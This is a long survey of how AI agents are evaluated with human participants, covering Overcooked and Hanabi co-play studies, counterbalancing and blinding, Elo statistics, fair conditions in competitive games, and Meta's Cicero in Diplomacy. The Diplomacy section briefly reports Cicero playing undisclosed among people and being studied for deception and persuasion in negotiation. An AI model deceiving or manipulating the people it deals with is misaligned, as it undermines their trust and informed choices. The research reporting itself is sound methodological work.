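# Evaluating AI agents with human participants: study design, preference elicitation and threats to validity

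## Why agents are tested with people, and what such a test can show

Human evaluation of AI agents covers methods in which people work with an AI system, compete with it or judge what it produces, so that researchers can learn how it performs with people. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions over several steps in a task it shares with a person. The people are called participants, and their behaviour and answers are the data. In a co-play study, participants act in the same task as the agent, as its partner or opponent. Researchers run these studies because an agent can score very well alongside a copy of itself and still be a poor partner for a person, or one that the person dislikes.

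### Two games and a gap in the scores

Much of the research uses two cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players move cooks around a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points, and the players try to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. The main difficulty depends on the kitchen's layout. In Cramped Room the cooks get in each other's way, in Forced Coordination neither can finish a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit players do better by passing onions over the counter than by carrying them around it.

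*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order, for a perfect score of 25. Players see their partners' cards but not their own. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a number and points out all of a partner's cards that match it. Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding. Three wrong plays end the game. Under the published rules the team then scores zero, but many researchers count the cards played up to that point, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

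The easiest way to test an agent in either game is self-play, which pairs it with a copy of itself. Cross-play pairs it with a different agent, often one trained by the same method from a different seed, the random starting point of a training run. Zero-shot coordination means working well with a new partner without practicing together first. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores depends on the task. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents from different seeds on each Overcooked layout. On the Cramped Room layout, the agents averaged 259 points with copies of themselves and 257 with one another. On Counter Circuit, the averages were 163 and 59.

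People widen the gap further. In 2021 Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, gathered the published two-player scores of many agents. Four that learned by trial and error show the pattern:

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an unfamiliar AI partner | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | not reported |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | not reported |
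| SAD+AUX | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Other-Play scores 1.6 points lower with an unfamiliar agent than with a copy of itself, and another 6.7 points lower with a person. The size of the drop is uncertain because the figures come from separate experiments under different conditions, and the score with people comes from a small group and only two shuffles of the deck.

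Carroll and colleagues explain why competition tends to hide this weakness. Suppose an agent assumes that the other player makes no mistakes. In their competitive example, it picks the move that guarantees 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person blunders. In their cooperative example, it picks the move that would give both players 8 points, but both get 1 if the person blunders. Agents that train together can also settle on private signals. Some Hanabi agents learned to use a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable, which no human partner would guess.

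People may dislike playing with an agent even when they score well with it. Siu and colleagues had 29 adults play three games of Hanabi with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, an agent that follows hand-written rules, without telling them which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but participants favoured SmartBot on seven of eight comparison questions, including which agent they trusted more and which they understood better. They showed no preference on the eighth, about mental workload. Three participants reached 24 points with Other-Play, the best result anyone had with it, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the team worked, one participant got a headache from the stress of the AI agent's bad play. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña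 and colleagues, 2025) reports a later Hanabi experiment with 241 people, which confirmed that score only weakly predicts how much people like an agent.

Researchers therefore collect both objective measures, which come from the task itself (such as score, wins or time), and subjective measures, which participants report (such as ratings of trust or teamwork). *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used both. In its study, 73 participants from the online platform Prolific each played Overcooked with six agents in random order, and the researchers recorded the points and asked participants to rate the agents on a five-point scale. The agent that earned the most points with people was also rated the most adaptable and the least frustrating, which the researchers could not have known from the points alone.

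### Five kinds of study

Having a person play with an agent shows how well the pair performs and how the person finds the experience. Because the score belongs to the pair, it is hard to tell a weak agent from a hard game. Comparing the agent with a human partner helps. In a Hanabi study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 participants played two rounds with another person and two with each of two agents.

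*Playing against an agent* shows how strong it is against people, and whether they find it a worthwhile opponent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) had participants play Slime Volleyball, a simple video game, against an agent or another person for 30 points each. They used rally length as a sign of skill. Rallies against the agent lasted longer, but largely because the agent kept returning the ball, so rally length revealed little about how well the people played.

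*Using an agent as a customer or client* fits cases where the participant needs something, such as a refund or a booking, and the agent is meant to provide it. The study can show whether people got what they needed and whether they would come back. This setup differs from partnership in a game because the agent may also serve a company whose interests differ from the customer's.

A randomized trial of people with and without AI measures the effect of access to the system. The researcher randomly assigns participants to work with or without the AI and compares the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives this definition and notes that such trials are also called "human uplift studies". Such a trial can show that programmers finish sooner with an assistant, but to show that one assistant is a better partner than another, the researcher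 must also assign the assistants at random.

*Judging outputs* is the cheapest way to involve people. Participants read or watch what agents produced and rate it or pick the better of two. This shows which output people prefer on inspection. Participants never have to rely on the agent, wait for it or recover from its mistakes, so they can still prefer the output of an agent that is exhausting to work with.

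### What researchers have studied so far

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews 54 experiments on human-AI teams from 53 papers. The most common team was one human with one AI (34 papers). The most common applications were games (10 papers), classification tasks such as labelling images (8), and aviation, military and space settings (7). Most experiments ran in simulations or other purpose-made set-ups (29) or in commercial games (17).

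The studies used the word "team" for very different arrangements. In the largest group, 18 studies, an AI made recommendations and one person decided. In another 11, three or more members with different roles worked closely together. Only four studies paired one person and one AI as equals in the same role, for example as teammates in the car-football game Rocket League. Hughes and Habli doubt that findings about shared leadership in such a pair apply to a person who accepts or rejects recommendations. They ask researchers to report how a team divides its roles and decisions, as well as how many members it has. Only one study involved serving a customer, and none involved negotiation.

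The review by Hughes and Habli leaves out much of the machine-learning work because they searched for papers from before April 2025 with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, and excluded papers about building AI systems. They list two experiments in the game Overcooked, while Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in that game, though many involve no human participants.

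### The case for testing with people, and for testing agents alone

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that the field should mainly evaluate human-AI teams. They say that researchers treat a problem as solved once an AI system working alone beats a human, and that this pushes developers, who build towards these tests, to make systems that replace people. Economic theory predicts that such systems displace workers and depress wages, while systems that complement human skill tend to raise productivity and employment. An AI tested alone also gets little credit for asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or adapting to a partner's intentions. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate system could make the team perform worse, because people struggled to predict a complex model's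 behaviour. They add that tests for dangerous uses of AI already evaluate a team, since the worry is what a person could do with the system's help.

The economic part of this case depends on how strongly tests steer developers, which is hard to measure. The other part has stronger support, because the Hanabi and Overcooked results show directly that evaluators cannot infer a team's result from the agent's own result.

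Kulveit and colleagues want to keep tests of agents alone. A self-driving car has to be safe without a helpful human beside it, and a test without people is fast, cheap and easy to repeat. Studies with people need ethical approval, recruitment and payment, and people vary in skill and motivation. For their 2025 experiment, Siu and colleagues could run 125 games for every pair of agents on a single computer, but they had time to test only eight agents with people. Scores without people also provide a baseline. McDonald and Gonzalez's Overcooked agent delivered about 7.5 dishes per round when paired with a copy of itself, and human-agent pairs fell well short of that.

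The proposal that follows has three tiers. The first tests the AI alone to screen for basic ability. The second uses stand-ins for human teams while developers refine a design. These stand-ins include simulated users, which are models that play the part of a participant. The third uses real participants to test systems close to release.

### Four ways for a result to mislead

Whether real participants are worth the expense depends on what conclusions the results can support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adopts four kinds of validity from a 2002 textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell. These kinds of validity apply equally to co-play studies.

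**Construct validity** is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. In two studies of the game Overcooked, the team's score measured output but was a poor measure of cooperation. McDonald and Gonzalez analysed 23 participants who each played 20 rounds with the same agent. The score stayed flat, suggesting no learning, even though participants took on a larger share of the deliveries over time. The agent could do most of the work alone, so changes in what the human did barely affected the score. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) likewise found teams with high scores whose members hardly relied on each other's actions.

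Gessler and colleagues take the objection further and question whether the game itself is a good test of coordination. They let agents start practice rounds from a much wider range of situations, still playing only with copies of themselves. Cross-play scores in Counter Circuit rose from 59 to 140, and in Forced Coordination the gap between self-play and cross-play shrank from 61 points to 8. Much of the apparent failure to coordinate was unfamiliarity with the situation on the screen. Unfamiliarity explains less of the gap in a third layout, Coordination Ring, where 71 of the original 118 points remained.

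A study has **internal validity** if the thing the researcher varied caused the difference in results. In the Overcooked study in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026), 30 participants played three layouts with each of three agents, always in the same order: Forced Coordination, Pipeline, Asymmetric Advantages. If people did better in the last layout, it may have been easier or they may have had more practice, and the data cannot show which. The comparison between agents suffers less because the layout order was the same for every agent, but the order of the agents still needs to vary. Practice matters even in short sessions. In Siu and colleagues' 2021 Hanabi experiment, scores rose significantly from the first three games to the last three, but this did not favour either agent because the researchers had varied which one came first.

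**External validity** is the extent to which a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. Almost all the Overcooked papers that Zhang and colleagues describe test agents in the kitchens where they trained. When Zhang and colleagues tried 100 new layouts, agents trained in a single kitchen failed even with AI partners. A pleasant and productive session with such an agent in Counter Circuit is therefore no evidence that it would work well in another kitchen. Results also depend on who takes part. In the 2021 Hanabi study, 19 of the 29 participants rated themselves as experienced. They judged Other-Play more harshly than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. A study with mostly beginners might have found a much weaker preference for SmartBot.

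**Statistical conclusion validity** concerns whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. The same study found no significant difference in score between the two agents (p = 0.709), but this does not show that they were equally good, because individual results varied widely. Out of a possible 75 points over three games, the ten participants with the largest differences between agents scored 17 to 57 points more with one than with the other, and six of the ten did better with Other-Play. With that much variation among 29 people, the study could easily have missed a true difference of a point or two per game.

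## Designing a study in which people play alongside an agent

Many co-play studies follow a design from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a training method called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers trained 32 Overcooked agents, each by playing with copies of itself, and kept three snapshots of each: untrained, half trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to play well with all 96 snapshots, expecting that practice with partners of varied habits and skill levels would prepare it to play with people.

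The researchers recruited 114 people online. After instructions and a solo practice game, each participant played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens. The researchers shuffled the order of the kitchens and, for each kitchen, drew four of their five agents at random. After every two games, participants reported on a five-point scale which of the last two partners they preferred, and how strongly. That gave ten preferences per person and 1,140 in all, or about 114 for each pair of agents. Both partners in a comparison had played in the same kitchen, so an easy kitchen could not make one of them look better.

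People delivered the most soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent and preferred it to every other agent. They also clearly preferred an agent trained with a model that imitated human players over one trained within a population of agents (p = 0.003), even though teams delivered about equally many soups with each.

Later researchers have kept the outline of this design and changed most of its details.

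### A claim about an agent or about a method

A company choosing which of two finished agents to release needs to test only those two. In research papers, researchers usually claim that one training method produces better partners than another. That claim also covers agents nobody has trained yet, so they need to test several agents from each method, each trained from a different seed.

The same training method can produce agents of very different quality depending on the random seed. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, 12 training runs of one method averaged 155.5 points in a three-player kitchen, with a standard deviation of 48.4.

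A lucky training seed can make one of two equally good methods look better. Suppose agents from each method average 100 points with people, and the standard deviation from seed to seed is 20 points. If researchers train one agent per method, the two agents will differ by more than 20 points 48% of the time. With eight agents per method, the two averages will differ by that much only about 5% of the time. Recruiting more participants does not solve the problem, because it only makes the estimates of the same agents' scores more precise. Selecting the best agent makes the problem worse, because the best of five will, on average, score 23 points above its own method's average. Researchers should therefore choose the seeds before they see any scores, or apply the same selection rule to every method.

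Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents with each of six methods, and each of their 73 participants played with one randomly drawn agent per method. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with 40 participants, six methods and five seeds per method, so about eight people played with each agent. Drawing agents at random keeps one lucky training run from deciding the result, but researchers learn little about any single agent because so few people play with it.

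The agents also need to come from separate training runs. When Strouse and colleagues tested their methods with AI partners, they used five separately trained agents for most methods, but five agents from a single population for population training. Those five had learned from one another, so they provide weaker evidence about the method than five independent runs.

### Choosing the comparison agents

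A new method needs to beat the best existing one in a fair comparison. Most of the older methods that Zhang and colleagues tested produce agents for a single kitchen, so they trained those agents in the kitchens where participants would play. They did not train their own agent in those kitchens. This favoured the older methods, which makes the new agent's win more convincing.

Including an agent known to be weak shows whether a study can detect a difference between agents. Strouse and colleagues included an agent trained only with copies of itself, which earlier work had shown to be a poor partner, and it scored significantly below the Fictitious Co-Play agent. *Beyond Partner Diversity* compared only the three agents that had done best in simulation. Its new agent scored significantly higher in four of 12 comparisons. Each comparison used ten people or ten teams. Because the study included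 no agent known to be weak, readers cannot tell whether the other eight results reflect equally good agents or too little data.

Another useful comparison is between the new agent and a version without one of its components. Strouse and colleagues retrained their agent without the untrained and half-trained snapshots. Deliveries with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game, and the retrained agent also did significantly worse with real people, which suggests that much of the original agent's performance depended on those snapshots.

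Where possible, some participants should play with another person instead of the agent. If scores with the agent stay flat over many rounds, pairs of people playing the same rounds can show whether there was room to improve.

Human pairs are harder to run because two people have to be online at once and, if the game runs on a central server, every move must travel there and back. A slow connection can then make a person seem like a clumsy partner. McDonald and Gonzalez built the Multi-User Gymnasium, software that provides waiting rooms, matches players, runs the game in each player's browser and corrects for network delay.

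The setting can also bias ratings in favor of human partners. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, 20 of the 30 participants played in teams of two people and one agent, and they trusted their human teammates more than any of the agents. But nine of the ten teams played in person. The researchers banned talking but did not control gestures or glances, so some of that trust may have come from in-person cues that an agent on a screen could not give.

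### Choosing the task

The task must be hard enough for a better agent to score higher. Chaudhary and colleagues found no significant difference between their agent and the previous best in the Counter Circuit kitchen, and suspected that both were close to the highest possible score. In a harder kitchen, where players could make soup from onions or tomatoes and had to settle on one, their agent scored 38% higher than the previous best.

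The participant's place in the kitchen matters too. In Forced Coordination, one player can only pass ingredients and dishes, while the other cooks and delivers. An agent may be good at one job and bad at the other, so researchers should have it play both sides or limit their claims to the side it played.

A more basic problem is that the game may not test coordination at all. Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original Overcooked kitchens are unsuitable for measuring zero-shot coordination, because training agents from a wider range of situations closed much of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Both players can also see the whole kitchen, so neither needs to tell the other anything.

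This casts doubt on what earlier results mean. A method may win in Counter Circuit simply because it prepared its agent for more situations. Fictitious Co-Play could be an example, since untrained and half-trained partners leave the kitchen in many unusual states. The drop in score without the early snapshots is equally consistent with this explanation and with the one Strouse and colleagues gave, that the agent had learned to work with partners of different skill.

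The critique is limited because Gessler and colleagues paired agents only with other agents. They also took the extra practice situations from games among the same ten agents they later paired, so each agent had already seen the kinds of situation its partners would create. Preparing an agent for people in this way would require recordings of people playing.

A good partner to a person also has to cope with odd situations. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, leaving plates on several counters was enough to make some agents stand still in a corner and others repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion. High scores with people in the original kitchens are therefore evidence that an agent copes with what people do there, but not that it can work out a partner's intentions or agree on a signal.

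For claims of that kind, Gessler and colleagues built new kitchens in which only one player can see which soup to make. In one kitchen, a player can press a button that shows both players the recipe but deducts points. Agents that had practised in more situations averaged 156 points there with copies of themselves, but −17 with other agents that had practised the same way. The wider practice was no longer enough to make them work well with different partners.

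Researchers still use the old kitchens. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defends them by arguing that, when both players see everything, any difficulty must come from the partner's behaviour. The kitchens are a reasonable choice for studying how an agent shares space and divides work, but studies that use them can't support conclusions about communication.

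### How long people play

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, had 119 people play four-minute games of Overcooked. Each game lasted 2,400 steps, while most earlier studies used 400 or 600. They said they used longer games because their version of Overcooked had longer recipes, because they wanted to see agents adapt during a game, and because longer games make scores less random.

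| Study | Kitchens per person | Games with each agent | Steps per game | Total steps with each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 5 | about 4 | 300 | about 1,200 |
| Li and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | 3 | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

Step counts are not directly comparable between the two studies because the game ran at five steps per second for Strouse and colleagues and at ten for Li and colleagues. Participants in both studies spent about four minutes with each agent, but Li's participants did so in one stretch, which gave the agent time to adapt to a partner's habits.

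The length of play can affect which method scores highest. Li and colleagues also tested PACE, a method whose agents try to identify what kind of partner they have. With AI partners, it scored 313 points, while a simpler agent that does not try to identify its partner scored 344. The researchers suggest that PACE works well over repeated games but cannot learn enough about a partner within one. A study with a single short game per agent measures first impressions and disadvantages agents that improve as they learn about a partner.

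*NestRL* (2026) gave its 25 participants, who played two rounds of five games with each agent, more time to get used to their partners. Repeated games let researchers see whether a person and an agent improve as a pair, but they also tire participants and leave time to test fewer agents.

### One agent per person, or all of them

All these studies use a within-participant design, in which each person plays with every method or agent being compared. The alternative is a between-participant design, in which each person plays with only one.

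The main advantage of having everyone play with every agent is that differences between people cancel out. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 30 points because of players' skill and 20 points because of luck in each game. If 40 people each play one game with each of two agents, a person's skill affects both of their scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. If each person played with only one agent, the study would need 260 participants for an equally precise comparison.

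This saving depends on comparing each person's results across agents. Zhang and colleagues did this for the ratings. They lost much of the saving for the scores by using Welch's t-test, which treats the games with each agent as if different people had played them.

When each participant plays with several agents, one agent can affect how people play with the next or how they judge it. They may carry over a habit, get tired, or rate a mediocre partner highly because the one before was terrible. That contrast is useful for learning which of two agents people prefer, but misleading for predicting how satisfied they will be with the only agent they ever use.

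A between-participant design makes more sense when people cannot unlearn what one condition taught them. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested whether people benefit when an Overcooked agent explains what it is doing. Participants got written explanations, spoken ones or none, and played four 80-second games in Counter Circuit. If each person had played in all three conditions, they might still have understood the agent better after the explanations stopped. The researchers assigned people in blocks of six, two to each condition, which kept the groups almost equal in size. But with 38 participants, each group had only about 13 people, so a few skilled players could noticeably shift a group's average.

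Many studies mix the two designs. Li and colleagues had each person play with all three agents but in only one of three kitchens, and Zhang and colleagues likewise assigned each person to one of two kitchens. This keeps sessions short and the comparison between agents precise, but comparisons between kitchens are less precise because different people played in each.

### The order of the agents

When people meet several agents, the researcher has to vary the order. Four agents can appear in 24 orders, but four well-chosen ones are enough for a balanced schedule:

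| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

A quarter of the participants follow each row. Every agent appears once in each position, and every agent comes directly after every other agent exactly once. Suppose practice adds nothing to the first game, 10 points to the second, 16 to the third and 18 to the fourth. Each agent then gains 11 points on average from practice, so practice doesn't bias the comparison.

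The second property matters when an agent affects how people rate the next one. Suppose agent D is so frustrating that people rate the next agent one point higher. With a simple rotation (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), A follows D in three of the four groups, so its average rating rises by 0.75 points while B's and C's don't change. In the balanced schedule, A, B and C each gain 0.25 points, so the comparison among those three is fair.

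Even the balanced schedule cannot remove the effect on D itself, because D never follows D. It gains nothing, and its gap to the others grows by 0.25 points. Lasting effects cause a bigger problem. Suppose agent A teaches people to pass onions over the counter, which adds 10 points to every later game. B, C and D each come after A in two of the four groups, so each gains 5 points on average. A gains nothing, so it will appear to be the worst even if all four agents are equally good.

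Researchers can check for carry-over by comparing the agents using only each participant's first game, before any other agent could have influenced the participant. With 40 participants and four agents, ten people start with each agent, which is too few for a precise comparison. But if the ranking from first games differs sharply from the overall ranking, carry-over is a likely reason.

Several of these studies, including those by Zhang, Li and Chaudhary and their colleagues, randomized the order of the agents for each person instead of using a balanced schedule. This works well with many participants but can leave a small group unbalanced. Ten people in *Beyond Partner Diversity* played alone with three agents in random order. With so few people, there is a 23% chance that one of the agents comes first for six or more of them.

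Varying the kitchen order as well would have been difficult in that study. The three agents can appear in six orders and so can the three kitchens, which makes 36 combinations for ten people. Fixing the kitchen order was therefore a sensible compromise. The two-person teams faced the same limit, because 20 people in pairs produce only ten team scores per game.

### Practice, pace and blinding

Practice before the first real game reduces the effect of order, because people improve fastest at the start. Strouse and Li and their colleagues had participants practise alone, which teaches the controls but not how to share a kitchen. In *NestRL*, participants played a practice game and then ten games with agents that follow hand-written rules. These games teach people to work with a partner, but they may also favour tested agents that behave like the rule-based ones. *Beyond Partner Diversity* offered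 unlimited practice in Pipeline or Asymmetric Advantages, two of the three test kitchens. People then started the real games in the third, where they had not practised.

Agents can also act much faster than people. In the game used by Li and colleagues, an agent could take ten actions per second, while people typically took three or four. The researchers slowed the agents to match, and acknowledged that this might have hurt the agents' planning. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, the game waited until every player had chosen an action. This removed the agents' speed advantage, but also the time pressure that makes Overcooked hard for people. A game of 400 steps took three to six minutes.

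Participants should not know which method produced their partner, since they might favour the one they believe is new. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) hid the method and counterbalanced the order of the agents. Strouse and colleagues used neutral names such as "Partner A". Researchers can still tell participants that their partner is an AI without revealing the method.

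Anyone who runs sessions in person should not know which agent is playing either, because a hint or a change in tone can influence participants. The software can assign the agents and hide the assignments until the analysis. At the end, researchers can ask participants which partner they think the team built. If most choose the new agent, the blinding may have failed, although they may have just guessed that the best player was the new one.

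## Designing a study in which people play against an agent

When people play against an agent, the result depends on the people as well as the agent. An agent that wins 80% of its games may be excellent, or it may have played beginners, people who were not trying, or strong players who had no time to find its weaknesses.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent on the public ranking ladder of an online strategy game. Two players spread armies across a grid, see only the area around their own territory and try to capture each other's base. Over two months, the agent played 1,147 rated games against opponents assigned by the site's matchmaking and won 82.5% of them. It won 88% of its games against people with ratings below 80 but 70% against people with ratings of 100 or more, so the overall win rate depends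 on who happened to be online. The agent's results against the two highest-rated players, whom it beat 189–67 and 32–18, are better evidence for the claim that it is stronger than the best humans.

Few studies can find that many strong opponents. *VGC-Bench* (2025) tested an agent for competitive Pokémon battles against three people. The agent won all five matches against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Even five wins out of five leaves the agent's true win rate uncertain, because an agent with a true win rate of only 55% would achieve that result one time in 20.

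### Elo ratings and the number of games

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, puts all players on one scale and predicts results from the gap between their ratings. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player who is 50 points ahead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)), or about 0.57. If no games end in a draw, that player should win about 57% of them. Elo is a special case of the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers also use to score preferences.

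Small advantages take many games to detect. The table gives the number of independent, decisive games a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage of a given size (80% power), using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

| Elo advantage | Expected win rate | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 54% | about 1,520 |
| 50 | 57% | about 380 |
| 100 | 64% | about 100 |
| 200 | 76% | about 27 |

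When an agent's win rate varies from person to person, a fixed number of games gives a more precise estimate of its average win rate if the games are spread over more people. Suppose an agent plays 38 games against each of ten people and wins 57% on average, but its true win rate varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points because its style suits some opponents better than others. The 380 games are then only as informative as about 150 independent ones. However many more games the same ten people played, the total would be worth at most about 245 independent games, because another ten people might have done better or worse. With 190 people playing two games each, the 380 games would be worth about 365.

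If the claim is only about those ten people, or about one champion, differences between people no longer matter. But the games can still depend on one another, because players learn and get tired.

Two opponents played a third of the Generals.io agent's games, 249 and 130 respectively. Straka and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.2 points either way for the overall win rate, which is probably too narrow because it treats every game as independent. One person can also have several accounts. The player with 249 games used three, which the researchers merged after confirming who owned them.

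They were more careful when comparing the agent's rating with everyone else's. They recalculated Elo ratings from all 173,776 ranked games on the ladder in those two months, then repeated the calculation 20,000 times, each time on a random sample of whole days. Sampling whole days preserves any dependence among games played on the same day, but not dependence between days.

The strength of this result depended on a setting called K. After each game, a player's rating changes by K times the difference between the actual and the expected score, so a higher K gives more weight to recent games. The agent came first at every setting the researchers tried. With K at 10, where a rating reflects roughly the last 40 games, there was a 0.3% chance that some other player was at least as strong as the agent. With K at 40, where a rating reflects roughly the last ten, the chance was 25%, because someone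 among thousands of players is usually on a winning streak. Researchers should choose K before they see the results, or report several values as this study did.

### Making the conditions fair

An agent can beat a person by being faster rather than playing better. Capping its actions per second solves only part of the problem, because it can still react sooner. In Generals.io, each side can make at most one move every half second. The agent took about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, so it could respond to almost any change on the next turn. A person takes around a quarter of a second just to react to something on a screen, and then has to decide and press a key. Researchers can also delay the information that reaches the agent, and they should report both the cap and the delay.

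The two sides should also have the same information. The Generals.io agent could not see through the fog that hides most of the map, but its input included the last known size of each enemy army and an exact record of the opponent's total land and troops over 512 turns. A person has to remember all this. The difference is fair if the researchers want to know who wins at Generals.io, since memory is part of the game, but less fair if they want to claim that the agent has better strategic judgment.

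Time per move can matter as much as the choice of opponent. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (Yangcheng Evening News) reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin had five hours per game and 30 seconds per move after that, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. Shin also started each game with a two-stone handicap, a lead of about 17 points.

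Shin lost the first game, then won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Both margins were smaller than the head start, so KataGo gained ground even in the games it lost. PC Gamer's September headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, left out the handicap, so a reader who saw only the headline would draw the wrong conclusion about who is stronger. When an agent wins every even game, researchers can measure how far ahead it is by finding the handicap at which a person wins half the time.

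People also need a reason to try. If a person is exactly as good as the agent but gives up early in one game out of ten, the agent will win 55% of the games, which looks like a 35-point Elo advantage. Resignations are common online and ended 3,764 of 10,000 ranked games that Straka and colleagues sampled. Most of those players may have been losing anyway, but researchers should record resignations and check the positions where they happened. They also need a rule for lost connections. The Generals.io team counted a lost connection as a loss for its agent.

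Paying people to play seriously can be expensive. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which tests poker programs, points out that top professionals expect to be paid what they could earn in high-stakes games. Poker also involves so much luck that matches have to run for weeks to reach a statistically significant result.

People may play differently if they know that their opponent is an AI. According to 羊城晚报, Go professionals tend to back away when an AI starts a fight because they assume it has already worked out what follows. They could lose games this way if the AI has made a mistake. Researchers have tested the effect of knowing more directly with the prisoner's dilemma. Hiding the AI's identity avoids the problem, but the results may not predict how the AI will do once everyone knows they are playing an AI. Researchers should report what players knew and, where they can, compare informed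 and uninformed opponents.

### Several players and negotiation

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory, and an agent needs allies to do well. On each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all reveal their moves at once, with no obligation to keep their promises.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in theory produce an unbeatable strategy. That guarantee does not hold when players can cooperate, as in Hanabi and Overcooked. An earlier agent was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because it did not behave as human allies expected.

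*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent from Meta that combines a language model with a planning system. The planner predicts the other players' moves and chooses Cicero's own, and the language model writes messages that fit the plan. The researchers entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league, where it faced 82 people.

Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points in a game, compared with the 14.3% that seven equally good players would each average. Its opponents' average of 12.4% is a less useful comparison because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average determines theirs. Cicero also ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games.

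The agent came first in a tournament with 21 participants, but the scoring makes that result harder to interpret. Each participant could play up to six games, and only their best three counted. This favours participants who play more games, and only six played five or more.

The site told users that it took part in AI research, but not which games included an AI. Players could not see one another's usernames, and the researchers revealed Cicero's role only after the study. Secrecy matters more here than in a two-player game, because six people who know which player is the AI can team up against it. One player said in a chat after a game that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the others did not pursue the idea.

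The league's pace may have helped Cicero. Negotiations lasted five minutes per turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspected that this time pressure kept people from noticing Cicero's occasional contradictions. They expected longer negotiations to be harder for the agent.

The scores also do not show whether Cicero won by negotiating or by choosing better moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people, with over 200 hours of human play. They coded the messages to separate tactical content from other language. Cicero consistently outplayed people but had trouble with deception and persuasion, so they concluded that its success came mainly from strategy. Researchers who claim that an agent negotiates well need this kind of analysis as well as a win rate.

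*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game, including negotiation. Researchers can use it to compare models without recruiting six people for every game. These comparisons cannot replace games with people, for the same reason that self-play was not enough for Cicero.

### Giving opponents time to learn

A person who meets an agent once has little chance to notice its habits. Several recent tests gave people longer.

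*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) tested Obscuro, an agent for a version of chess in which players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Obscuro first played people of mixed ability and lost three games. It then played 20 games against the world's strongest player, ten a day for two days, so that the player could study the first ten overnight. Obscuro won 16 and lost four. This is significantly better than an even record (p = 0.012), but with only 20 games, its true win rate against this player could be from 56% to 94%.

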